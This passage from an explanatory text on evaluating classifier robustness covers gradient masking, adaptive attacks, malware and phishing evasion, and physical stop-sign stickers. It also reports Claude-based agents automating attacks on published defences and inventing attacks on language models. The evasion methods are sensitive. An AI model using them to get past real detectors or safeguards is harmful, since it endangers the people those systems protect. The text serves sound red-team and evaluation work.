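One cause is a processing step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 107 and 108 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and gives projected gradient descent (PGD) no direction in which to change the pixel. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise 107 to 115, which rounds to 128. The classifier's input then changes by 32, four times the attacker's change.

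The attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation, but only when calculating slopes. They run the real defence, including the rounding, to get its scores. When working backwards from the scores to the pixels, they treat rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. This is roughly true, since rounding never changes a value by more than 16, and a rough direction is often enough. Researchers call the method backward pass differentiable approximation.

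Randomness is another cause. If the defence adds new noise on every run, each gradient is correct only for one draw of the noise, and a change that works against one draw may fail against the next. The attacker can deal with this by averaging the gradient over many draws:

average gradient = (1/n) × (gradient under draw 1 + … + gradient under draw n).

The random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of draws. Suppose the true slope for one pixel value is 0.1, and the noise makes individual measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, and a single draw gets that sign right only 54% of the time. The average of 100 draws gets it right 84% of the time, and the average of 400 draws 98%. But each step then takes 100 or 400 times as much computation, so testers are tempted to use too few draws. *Auto-ART* proposes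 at least 50 draws as a standard for randomised defences.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own results suggest that they tested their defence with too few random draws of noise. The attack reduced their strongest CIFAR-100 model's accuracy to 37%. The reported 48% appears to be the accuracy after they reran the attacked images through the network with new noise. If so, about one image in ten had fooled the network only with particular draws of noise.

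The last common cause is saturated scores, which make the slopes of the loss vanish. AutoAttack's second attack avoids this problem, but AutoAttack has no equally general method for the other two causes, because the right approximation depends on the step the designer added.

### The adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with knowledge of how it works. Zhang and colleagues found that Ensemble Everything Everywhere masks gradients through its randomness and the way it combines the layers.

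In the table of dog and car scores, the car's final score of −2 comes from layer B, so its gradient contains almost no information about how to fool layer A. If the attacker changes B's score enough, another layer supplies the selected value and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed this switching and counted it as a strength, because the attacker's target keeps changing. But it only obstructs an attacker who follows the gradient of CrossMax itself.

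Zhang and colleagues instead calculated gradients through an ordinary average of the layers' scores, which changes smoothly and includes every layer. They also averaged the gradients over many random draws. The substitute only has to point the search in a useful direction, because the finished images are judged by whether they fool the real defence, with CrossMax and the noise restored.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan got such different results from Zhang and colleagues because they replaced CrossMax, the defence's selection step, with an average and then measured how robust the altered defence was. Zhang and colleagues used the average to find images that would defeat the original defence.

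Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 model was smaller than the one that had scored 72%, so the two papers' CIFAR-10 figures aren't before-and-after results for the same model.

### An error in the attack

Those figures correct the first version of the re-evaluation, which put the remaining accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that this result was partly due to a bug.

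The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image that the last round had produced. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the image at the start of the round, which should have been the original photograph. The permitted changes therefore added up, to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, with a possible maximum of 160/255. In one image that Fort reproduced, the change had reached 83/255 and was easy to see. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the paper's senior author, acknowledged the mistake within days of hearing about it.

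A tester can catch this kind of error with a few lines of code, separate from the attack, that compare every finished image with its original. Without this check, testers can underestimate a defence's robustness as easily as they can overestimate it by using a weak attack.

Even after the correction, the defence appeared only around half as robust as the original paper had reported. Fort, who designed it, ran his own attack within the proper budget on a larger network than the one Zhang and colleagues had used. He reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46% for the same kind of network in the original paper.

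Fort also questioned whether all the remaining failures were real. At a lecture, he showed the audience two successfully attacked images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues had already used a more careful method to raise similar doubts about some attacked images from a different network, so the objection is reasonable in principle. But two selected images and a restricted list of answers can't account for a drop of about fifty points.

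### Warning signs

A tester who sees any of the following should suspect that the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.

1. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and can copy their method, so the best white-box attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, the gradient is probably misleading it.
2. An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero. With no limit, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and a working classifier will output "truck". An attack that can't find even this change isn't searching properly, and its failures at 8/255 mean little.
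3. More attack steps keep lowering accuracy. The reported figure then depends on when the tester stopped. The tester should plot accuracy against the number of steps and continue until the curve is flat, and do the same for the number of random draws.

Zhang and colleagues found versions of the first and third signs in Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The signs don't all appear together. PGD never moves from its starting point against the defence that rounds pixel values, so its curve is flat however many steps it takes. That defence would pass the third check but fail the second.

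The figures in a paper that proposes a defence sometimes show that its tests went wrong. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, described such a case in a paper accepted by a leading security conference. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line brought the model's accuracy down to 0%.

### Defences broken in batches

Researchers have been breaking published defences by these methods for years, often many at a time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight defences broken by a single evaluation in 2018 and thirteen by another in 2020, though *Auto-ART* gives seven for 2018. The 2018 evaluation identified hidden gradients as a systematic cause of false claims. By 2025, later analysis had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective, and researchers no longer considered breaking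 another one much of a contribution.

Later defences have had the same problem. *Auto-ART* describes 2025 work on diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean a picture before classification. The method's apparent robustness collapsed once testers calculated the gradients correctly and took enough samples to account for its randomness. Badly chosen training settings can cause gradient masking even in some forms of adversarial training.

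This record gives red teams good reason to start by doubting any new defence that has faced only standard attacks. Not every defence fails, though. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has lost only a few points of accuracy to later attacks.

### Language-model agents as attackers

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, which is one reason so many defences are not tested with one. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language-model agents, which can run code and act on the results, could design these attacks instead.

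They searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of manual work, usually because it depended on outdated software. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 teaching versions of known defences from a Google course, written to be easy to read.

An agent received the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. The table gives results for agents built on Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic. The last two rows come from the July 2025 version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

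| Attacker | Real defences broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The March version of the paper gives the count behind the 13% figure as six of 51 defences in one place and nine in another. Either way, the agent did far better on the teaching versions. Success on tidy code was a poor guide to success on real code, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences than its predecessor but fewer of the teaching versions.

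Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in four stages, which shows where the attacks failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. It completed a one-step attack on 13 and a full iterative attack on 11. Almost all the failures at the gradient stage came from steps in the defences that had no usable slope and for which the agent couldn't find a smooth approximation. In one case, it made up a gradient that added up the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction.

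These scores are out of date. The best result on real defences rose from 21% to 37% between the March and July versions, and language models have improved a great deal since. Agents now also invent attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents produced attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods, and argues that every new defence should be tested against this kind of automated attack.

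### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone can check that an image is within the budget and that the unmodified classifier gets it wrong. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Those failures aren't evidence of how robust the defences were.

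A failed attack is informative when it would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. A tester can check this by running the same attack on an undefended network, or on a copy of the defence with one component removed. If the attack breaks those easily, passes the three checks above and still fails on the full defence, the defence has at least stopped a competent attack. A better attack might still succeed, so even the 11% that remained for Ensemble Everything Everywhere may be too high.

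A report should therefore state how hard the attacker tried. Carlini and colleagues set no limit on an agent's resources, but they urge researchers to publish the number of failed attempts, the running time and the cost. Their own attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A determined attacker might spend far more, so a defence that survived these attacks has withstood only a small effort.

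"Robust accuracy 62%" gives too little information for a red team's report. A more useful entry, with invented figures, would say that the classifier still labelled 62% of 1,000 images correctly under a white-box attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, using 200 steps, five restarts and 100 random draws per step. It would also say that accuracy stopped falling after step 120, that one researcher spent three days adapting the attack to the defence, and that two other attacks were less effective. The classifier's owner can then compare those three days with the time a real attacker would be willing to spend. If a successful attack would earn fraudsters enough to justify a month's work, the test was too short.

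## Malware detectors facing attackers who see only the verdict

The attackers in the image tests could usually compute the classifier's gradients, but malware writers rarely can. They can submit a file to an antivirus product and see whether it blocks the file, but often they learn nothing else. The product may base its verdict on a list of known threats, some hand-written rules and a classifier trained on labelled files.

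### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published a method for bypassing CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a classifier. Its researchers had analysed the product's engine and model and found that the model relied heavily on strings, the runs of readable text inside a file, and gave much safer scores to files containing strings from a certain video game. Adding those strings to a malicious file changed its score enough to evade detection. According to Skylight's summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, this worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

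SC Media, a security news outlet, traced the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had put some of the game's files on a list of approved programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal", and its product still caught about 40 of the 384 files. According to a vulnerability note by Jonathan Spring, Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July and patched it on 21 July.

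Like the word "george" in the spam filter, the game's strings were a harmless sign to which the classifier gave too much weight. Skylight knew far more than the verdict because it could take apart a product that customers install on their own computers. It needed that access only to discover which strings help. Anyone who knows those strings can add them without seeing a score or sending a query. An owner who assumes that outsiders see only verdicts should therefore also consider what one well-equipped researcher could find and publish.

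### A changed program still has to work

The pixel budgets used for images make little sense for programs. Changing one byte can crash a program, while adding thousands of bytes that it never uses leaves its behaviour unchanged. The attacker must instead ensure that the altered file still runs and does the same thing. Testers check this by running the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does.

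Most detectors also work from a summary of the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset for testing malware detectors, reduces each Windows program to 2,568 numbers. These features include the file's size, how random its bytes look and whether it contains certain patterns of text. An attack on features changes such numbers directly, much as projected gradient descent (PGD) changes pixel values, while an attack on real objects changes the file itself, and the attacker has to accept whatever features result. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalizes this difference and calls the two settings feature space and problem space.

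An attack can change a detector's input features directly or change the program they are computed from. The difference hardly matters for photographs, because every set of pixel values is a picture, but many lists of 2,568 feature values describe no program that could exist. Changing a program to alter one feature can also alter others. Suppose a detector's score is 2a + 3b, where a and b are two features and a high score means "malicious". An attack that changes only feature a, lowering it by 1, lowers the score by 2. If every real change to the program that lowers a by 1 also raises b by 0.5, the score falls by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the attacker needs four times as many changes to get the same reduction. *Intriguing Properties* calls features like b side-effect features.

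The same work distinguishes two ways to search for a real object that evades detection. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker computes which features should change and looks for real alterations that approximate those changes. In a problem-driven search, the attacker tries alterations known to keep the object working and keeps those that help it evade detection.

An attack on features can make a detector look weaker than it is, because some of the feature values that evade the detector could not belong to any real file. The usual error in image tests is the opposite, with a weak attack making the classifier look stronger than it is. A red team should have a working file that evades the detector before reporting success.

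### Three attacks that need no access to the model

The standard black-box methods are easiest to follow on an abstract classifier that takes a list of numbers and either accepts or flags it. The attacker has a flagged input and wants the closest input that the classifier accepts.

Transfer asks the least of the target:

1. Collect inputs of the kind the target classifies, with labels from public data or from the target's own verdicts.
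2. Train another classifier, the substitute, on them.
3. Use the substitute's gradients to alter the flagged input until the substitute accepts it.
4. Send the result to the target.

An attack developed on a substitute classifier works against the target to the extent that the two have learned similar patterns. Lord and colleagues, in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, used a substitute's gradients to guide a search on the target. Their attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against one image network, with a median of six queries. However, the defended network of Mądry and colleagues lost barely a percentage point of accuracy on adversarial images prepared using an ordinarily trained copy.

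If the target returns a confidence score, the attacker can estimate its slopes directly. Say the score for "bad" is 0.80. Raising the first number by 0.1 changes the score to 0.83, and raising the second by 0.1 instead changes it to 0.74. The slopes are about +0.3 and −0.6, so the attacker lowers the first number a little, raises the second twice as much, and measures again. With thousands of numbers, one query for each would be slow. The attacker can instead move all of them at once in a random direction u and compute

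slope along u ≈ (score at x + hu − score at x − hu) / 2h,

where h is a small step. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging over many random directions gives a rough gradient. (Square Attack, from AutoAttack, does without slopes altogether.)

Small steps are of little use against a detector made of decision trees, because the trees compare features to fixed thresholds and the score doesn't change until a feature crosses one. The classifiers that Joyce and colleagues trained are of this kind.

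An attacker who sees only the target's verdict can still find the decision boundary and move along it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the pattern that most such attacks share.

1. Pick a direction that leads from the flagged input to some accepted one, however different.
2. Query the midpoint of the line between them. If the target accepts it, search the half nearer the original, and otherwise the farther half. Continue until the boundary's position is clear.
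3. Change the direction slightly at random and query a point at the same distance. If the target accepts it, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Repeat for many random changes.
4. Turn towards the changes that helped, and go back to step 2.

The first attack that used only the classifier's verdict needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later versions cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

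Debenedetti and colleagues tested these attacks on images. The method requires being able to query any point on a line between two inputs, which is possible with images because a blend of two photographs is still an image. A blend of two programs usually won't run, so the published query counts are little help in estimating how many attempts a malware author needs.

### The evasion competition

Better evidence on malware comes from the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which asked entrants to get real malicious files past classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), the 2019 contest gave entrants white-box access to three models, and several people evaded all three at once. In 2020 the organisers returned only verdicts, ran the final files in a sandbox to check that they still worked,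 and took the number of queries into account when ranking entrants.

CUJO AI, a security company that helped run the 2020 contest, reports in *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) that about 60 people registered. Five got a working file past at least one model, and the models scanned files 5,654 times in all. CUJO AI noticed that entrants submitted files much more slowly once the number of queries could decide a tie.

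The contest's first announcement named the wrong winner because, during the last five days, a fault in the system had made it accept every file as working, including files that crashed. Ryan Reeves had taken the lead in the final hours, but after the correction first place went to Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná. Broken files had counted as evasions, just as images far over the perturbation limit had counted in the faulty attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

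The entrants also had more information than the verdicts. One of the three models in 2020 was public, and Ceschin and Botacin had built one of the other two. In 2021 the leading attackers were again the leading defenders, and CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) attributes a slight advantage to their inside knowledge. A contestant who has trained one of the targets has white-box access to it and can use it as a good substitute model when attacking the others.

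More than 120 people registered in 2021. For the first time, nobody got every malware sample past every model, though the top contestants each got between 25 and 32 samples past all of them. The winners made 600 queries and achieved 196 evasions, counting one evasion for each model a file got past. That is about three queries per evasion, but CUJO AI describes it as one query for every two evasions. The figures agree if the winners sent about 100 files to six models each and CUJO AI counted each file as one query when it calculated its ratio. Reported queries per evasion can therefore differ sixfold for the same results.

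Six classifiers built by contestants qualified as targets that year, each with a false positive rate under 1%. Attackers made almost 90,000 submissions to evade them, and the best models let through less than 0.2%. That figure is a share of attempts, and an attacker can fail many times with a file and still succeed. At 0.2%, 90,000 submissions would produce up to 180 evasions of a model. An owner who wants to know whether a determined attacker will get through needs the share of *original malware samples* for which someone eventually found a version that passed.

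The 2021 contest also had a track for phishing pages. Altered pages still had to look the same in a browser, and editing a web page is much easier than editing a compiled program. Four contestants got perfect scores, and most entrants needed between five and eight queries per evasion.

### When the attacker pays for being caught

Counting queries equally makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. It makes less sense for a security system, where a flagged upload can lead to a suspended account while an accepted one has almost no consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two:

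cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of being flagged).

In tests of existing verdict-only attacks on an image network, with the original class treated as the one the attacker had to escape, at least half of all queries were flagged. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged, while RayS needed 328, of which 244 were flagged. RayS had a higher share of its queries flagged but needed far fewer queries overall and had far fewer flagged.

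The RayS attack uses 64% of its queries to find the boundary by halving, and the network flagged 78% of those. HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries to check new directions one at a time, and the network flagged about half of those. More flags can be avoided in the search for the boundary. A more careful attacker can start on the accepted side and move towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first flag. This resembles the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. The table shows the results for a line of 1,000 points, with a base cost of 1 per query. In the middle row, the attacker moves 32 points at a time until the first flag, returns to the last accepted point, and continues one point at a time.

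| Method | Queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag adds 100 | Cost if a flag adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | about 5 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Large steps, then single steps | up to 63 | 2 | up to 263 | up to 2,063 |
| Single steps | up to 1,000 | 1 | up to 1,100 | up to 2,000 |

Halving always uses the fewest queries, but it never has the fewest flagged queries here. Debenedetti and colleagues applied similar changes to whole attacks and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The changes also altered how the attacks ranked by flagged queries. Among the original attacks measured by Euclidean distance, those with fewer total queries also had fewer flagged ones. After the redesign, OPT, originally the slowest, had fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump even though it made more queries in total.

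Some of these reductions in flags require too many extra queries to be useful. The version of HopSkipJump with the fewest flags reduced them by a factor of at most 1.8, but made 350 to 1,400 times as many accepted queries. An attacker benefits from that only if a flag is about a thousand times as harmful to them as an accepted query. The redesigned RayS did better, with less than half the flags and two to three times as many accepted queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes later attacks that balance the two kinds of query and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

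*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even the improved attacks still cause a few hundred flags, more than enough to alert a defender. Published attacks can also do worse outside the laboratory. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked commercial image services directly and found them harder to fool than research papers had suggested, partly because those papers made common mistakes in measuring efficiency.

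How much a flagged query hinders the attacker depends on where the detector runs. A website that classifies uploads can log every attempt and close the attacker's account. A vendor whose detector runs on the customer's own computer may never learn of the attempts, as Skylight's work on Cylance suggests. A red team should report total and flagged queries separately, so that the owner can weigh them for their own system.

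### Detectors age

A detector can start missing malware even if no attacker studies it, because new malware keeps replacing old. This is a form of distribution shift that security researchers call concept drift. The usual way of splitting data into training and test sets hides it.

Splitting files at random into training and test sets lets a malware detector learn from files that appeared after some of those it is tested on. Suppose a new malware family, a group of programs that share an origin, first appears in June. If researchers shuffle a year's files and set aside a fifth for testing, about four-fifths of the family ends up in the training data, so the test measures how well the detector recognises a family it was trained on. But the people whose computers the family attacked in early June had a detector trained no later than May, before the family appeared.

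Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that this error had inflated published results on Android malware. Some papers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, which made the problem look nearly solved. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years, training only on apps older than the test apps. They also corrected a second error, the use of test sets with an unrealistic proportion of malware. Too much malware in the test set raises precision, and therefore F1, for the same reason that the spam filter's alarms were more reliable in a mailbox with plenty of spam. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that regular retraining does not guarantee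 consistent performance.

Joyce and colleagues split their EMBER2024 dataset by date. They collected 50,500 files a week for 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, and used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. The labels come from VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. VirusTotal scanned each file again at least 30 days later. The researchers labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it in that scan, labeled it harmless if none did, and discarded the rest.

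Joyce and colleagues' detector caught 94.48% of the malware from the 12 later weeks with a false positive rate of 1%, which they take as a sign that it resists a few weeks of drift. But the average mostly reflects familiar malware, since twelve large families account for about a third of the malicious files. Only 2,709 malicious test files, or 0.9% of the malware in the test set, came from new families with at least ten members, so a detector could miss all of them and its detection rate would fall by less than a percentage point.

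EMBER2024 also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first and that at least five later recognised. Joyce and colleagues tested this set and the new families separately, mixing each with the same 303,000 harmless files.

| Malicious files in the test | Number | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| New families | 2,709 | 0.90 |
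| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.57 |

The full test set scores 0.997 on this measure, but it is a poor comparison because half of its files are malicious, which makes high precision much easier. The two rows are comparable, and if anything the mix favours the challenge set, where malicious files are about twice as common. The challenge set's lower score is good evidence that files that had evaded other detectors were harder for this one than files that were only new. Its ordinary AUC was 0.95, so reporting that figure alone would have hidden most of the problem.

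The challenge set does not measure resistance to a targeted attack, since nobody designed those files to fool this classifier. It also includes files from the training period, so age alone does not explain its difficulty. All the labels depend on antivirus products, so malware that no product had recognised by the second scan counts as harmless. Discarding the disputed files probably made the main test easier.

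### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that most research on adversarial examples covers attacks that criminals don't need. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector compares web pages with those of well-known brands. The cropped and blurred pages described earlier came from this data.

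In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, according to the researchers' slides (Vassilev and colleagues report 4,600 samples). The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A small subset of the others used tricks that had been known for decades.

This sample may leave out the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of the same kind, possibly the same one, that blocks pages with high scores, accepts pages with low scores, and sends only those in between to human analysts. A page that fooled the detector completely would get a low score and never reach the analysts. If some attackers computed gradients well, their pages would be the least likely to appear in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their own claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

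A later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of this problem because its sample didn't depend on any one detector being unsure. Ji and colleagues ran about 451,000 phishing pages from a shared industry list through detectors from the research literature. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and again found simple changes, such as removing a logo, recolouring it or writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals. But the phishers may never have encountered these research detectors, so they may have made some of the changes for other reasons. When Ji and colleagues made their own changes, both simple edits and gradient-based ones seriously weakened detectors that rely on logos.

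The claim has since spread to other fields without much new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, repeats it and cites Apruzzese and colleagues. It also argues that an outsider has neither the gradients nor an easy way to query such a system, and that blind changes take almost no effort.

The economic argument is stronger than the search for incidents because it explains why an attacker would choose a simpler method. CUJO AI uploaded ten malware samples from the 2020 competition to VirusTotal, where on average 79% of products detected them. The winners' modified versions reduced this to 62%, and a cruder change that used no machine learning reduced it to 53%. These results would have given a criminal little reason to study classifiers, although ten files are too few for a firm comparison and CUJO AI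 itself warned about the limits of such tests.

In real systems, attackers also face obstacles outside the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. The verdict draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so an attacker may not know which input caused it. A verdict-only attack that needs thousands of clear answers would be difficult to carry out there.

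Gradient-based tests are still useful to a red team. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, whereas a gradient-based attacker would calculate which changes to try. Both look for the same weaknesses, and the gradient mainly saves effort. A red team with a week and white-box access can use gradients to look for failures that thousands of criminals might find by trial and error over a year. It should also try crude tricks such as removing a logo.

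The number of queries is a poor measure of that effort. In the 2021 phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues found that both teams had relied on their knowledge of phishing, and that research papers on attacks never accounted for human time. The need for expert time is probably a large part of why elaborate attacks are rare, and language-model agents are making that time cheaper to replace.

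## Traffic-sign recognition attacked with printed stickers and signs

Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign has less control over what the classifier receives than a malware author, who can send a detector the exact file they altered. The printer, the weather and the moving camera all change the sticker pattern before it reaches the classifier. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), presented at a computer-vision conference in 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested whether an attack could survive those changes.

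### The stop-sign experiments

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers. One was trained on 17 kinds of American road sign and had 91% test accuracy. The other was trained on German signs and had 95.7% accuracy, although its stop signs were American because the researchers had no German ones to test. The attacker had white-box access and tried to make the American classifier output "Speed Limit 45" and the German one output "Speed Limit 80".

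Their attack looks for one pattern that works in many photographs of the same sign:

minimise over δ: λ × size of (M·δ) + printing error + average over photographs i of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), target class).

Here δ is the pattern, and M is a mask that confines it to the areas where the stickers will go. Tᵢ turns and shifts the pattern to match the position of the sign in photograph xᵢ. The loss is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Averaging the loss over photographs helps the pattern work at different distances, angles and light levels, much as averaging over random draws dealt with noise in the image defence. The weight λ penalises large changes, but there is no fixed pixel budget, and the stickers are plainly visible. Eykholt and colleagues shaped them like graffiti in the hope that people would ignore them.

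The researchers tested the attack in two ways. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. In the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove past at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary photographs fooled | Drive-by frames fooled |
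|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster | American | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 10 of 15 | not given |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The American classifier recognised the unaltered stop sign in every control photograph and frame, so its errors came from the alterations. But the researchers had cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, and a car would have to work without this manual step.

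### From the printer to the classifier

Printing is the first source of error, because a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. The attack therefore penalises unprintable colours. For each colour in the pattern, the penalty is the product of the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. The product is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly, and it grows as the nearest matches get worse. The camera may also fail to register changes as faint as those in the CIFAR-10 tests, so a physical attack needs much larger changes.

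When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images at random instead of by hand, keeping most of the sign in view, the art stickers produced the intended answer only 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They still caused some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, so it uses an object detector, a model that locates and labels the objects in a scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, found the altered stop signs in the original images and videos about as well as real ones.

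Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then redesigned the attack for detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They attacked a version of YOLO that divides each image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each. This detector misses a stop sign only if the probability of "stop sign" is below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes, so the attack lowers the highest of those probabilities. The first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers added random positions and rotations to the search.

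The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the altered sign, starting from 30 feet away. The attack was designed for YOLO, so the Faster R-CNN figures show how well it transfers.

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

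All four figures are lower outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles obscured the details of the pattern, leaving only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering clear. The stickers also worked poorly when part of the sign was out of frame, because one of the two stickers could be missing from the picture.

### Tests on commercial cars

All of these experiments used models that researchers could download or train. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four commercial cars. The attacks included the detector version of Eykholt's stickers. Some were meant to hide a real sign and others to make the car recognise a sign that wasn't there. The researchers ran each test three times at 5 mph and judged the outcome by what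 the car displayed to the driver.

The results varied widely from car to car. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system but did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected from earlier papers. A red team therefore can't use a result from one make of car to estimate the result for another.

The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason for the gap. Once one of these systems has recognised a sign, it can keep that sign in memory for the location even if the camera then fails to recognise it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign may therefore have to fool the system throughout the approach, because a single recognition can be enough for the system to store the sign. For the same reason, a fake sign may need to fool the system only briefly.

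### Why 90% of frames can mean 0% of passes

Suppose a car processes 20 frames as it approaches a stop sign, and stickers hide the sign in 90% of them. If the frames are independent and the car remembers any sign it recognises once, the chance that it misses the sign altogether is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

The attack succeeds on 12% of passes. If the car instead takes a majority vote over the 20 frames, as Eykholt and colleagues expected real vehicles to do, the same stickers almost always succeed. The frame rate is a poor predictor of the outcome without the rule for combining frames.

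However, frames from one approach to a sign are not independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the sign at almost the same size and in almost the same light, and the sign gets steadily larger as the car approaches. The table shows three ways stickers could fool exactly 90% of frames, again assuming that one recognition is enough.

| Pattern of failures | Passes in which the car misses the sign |
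|---|---|
| Each frame has a separate 90% chance of failing | 12% |
| All 20 frames fail on nine passes in ten, and none fail on the tenth | 90% |
| The first 18 frames fail on every pass, and the last two never do | 0% |

Distance causes failures of the third kind. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reproduced the stickers designed for YOLO and filmed them on a roadside sign from the driving lane. They measured how often the detector found the sign at each distance.

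| Distance | Unaltered sign found | Sign with stickers found |
|---|---|---|
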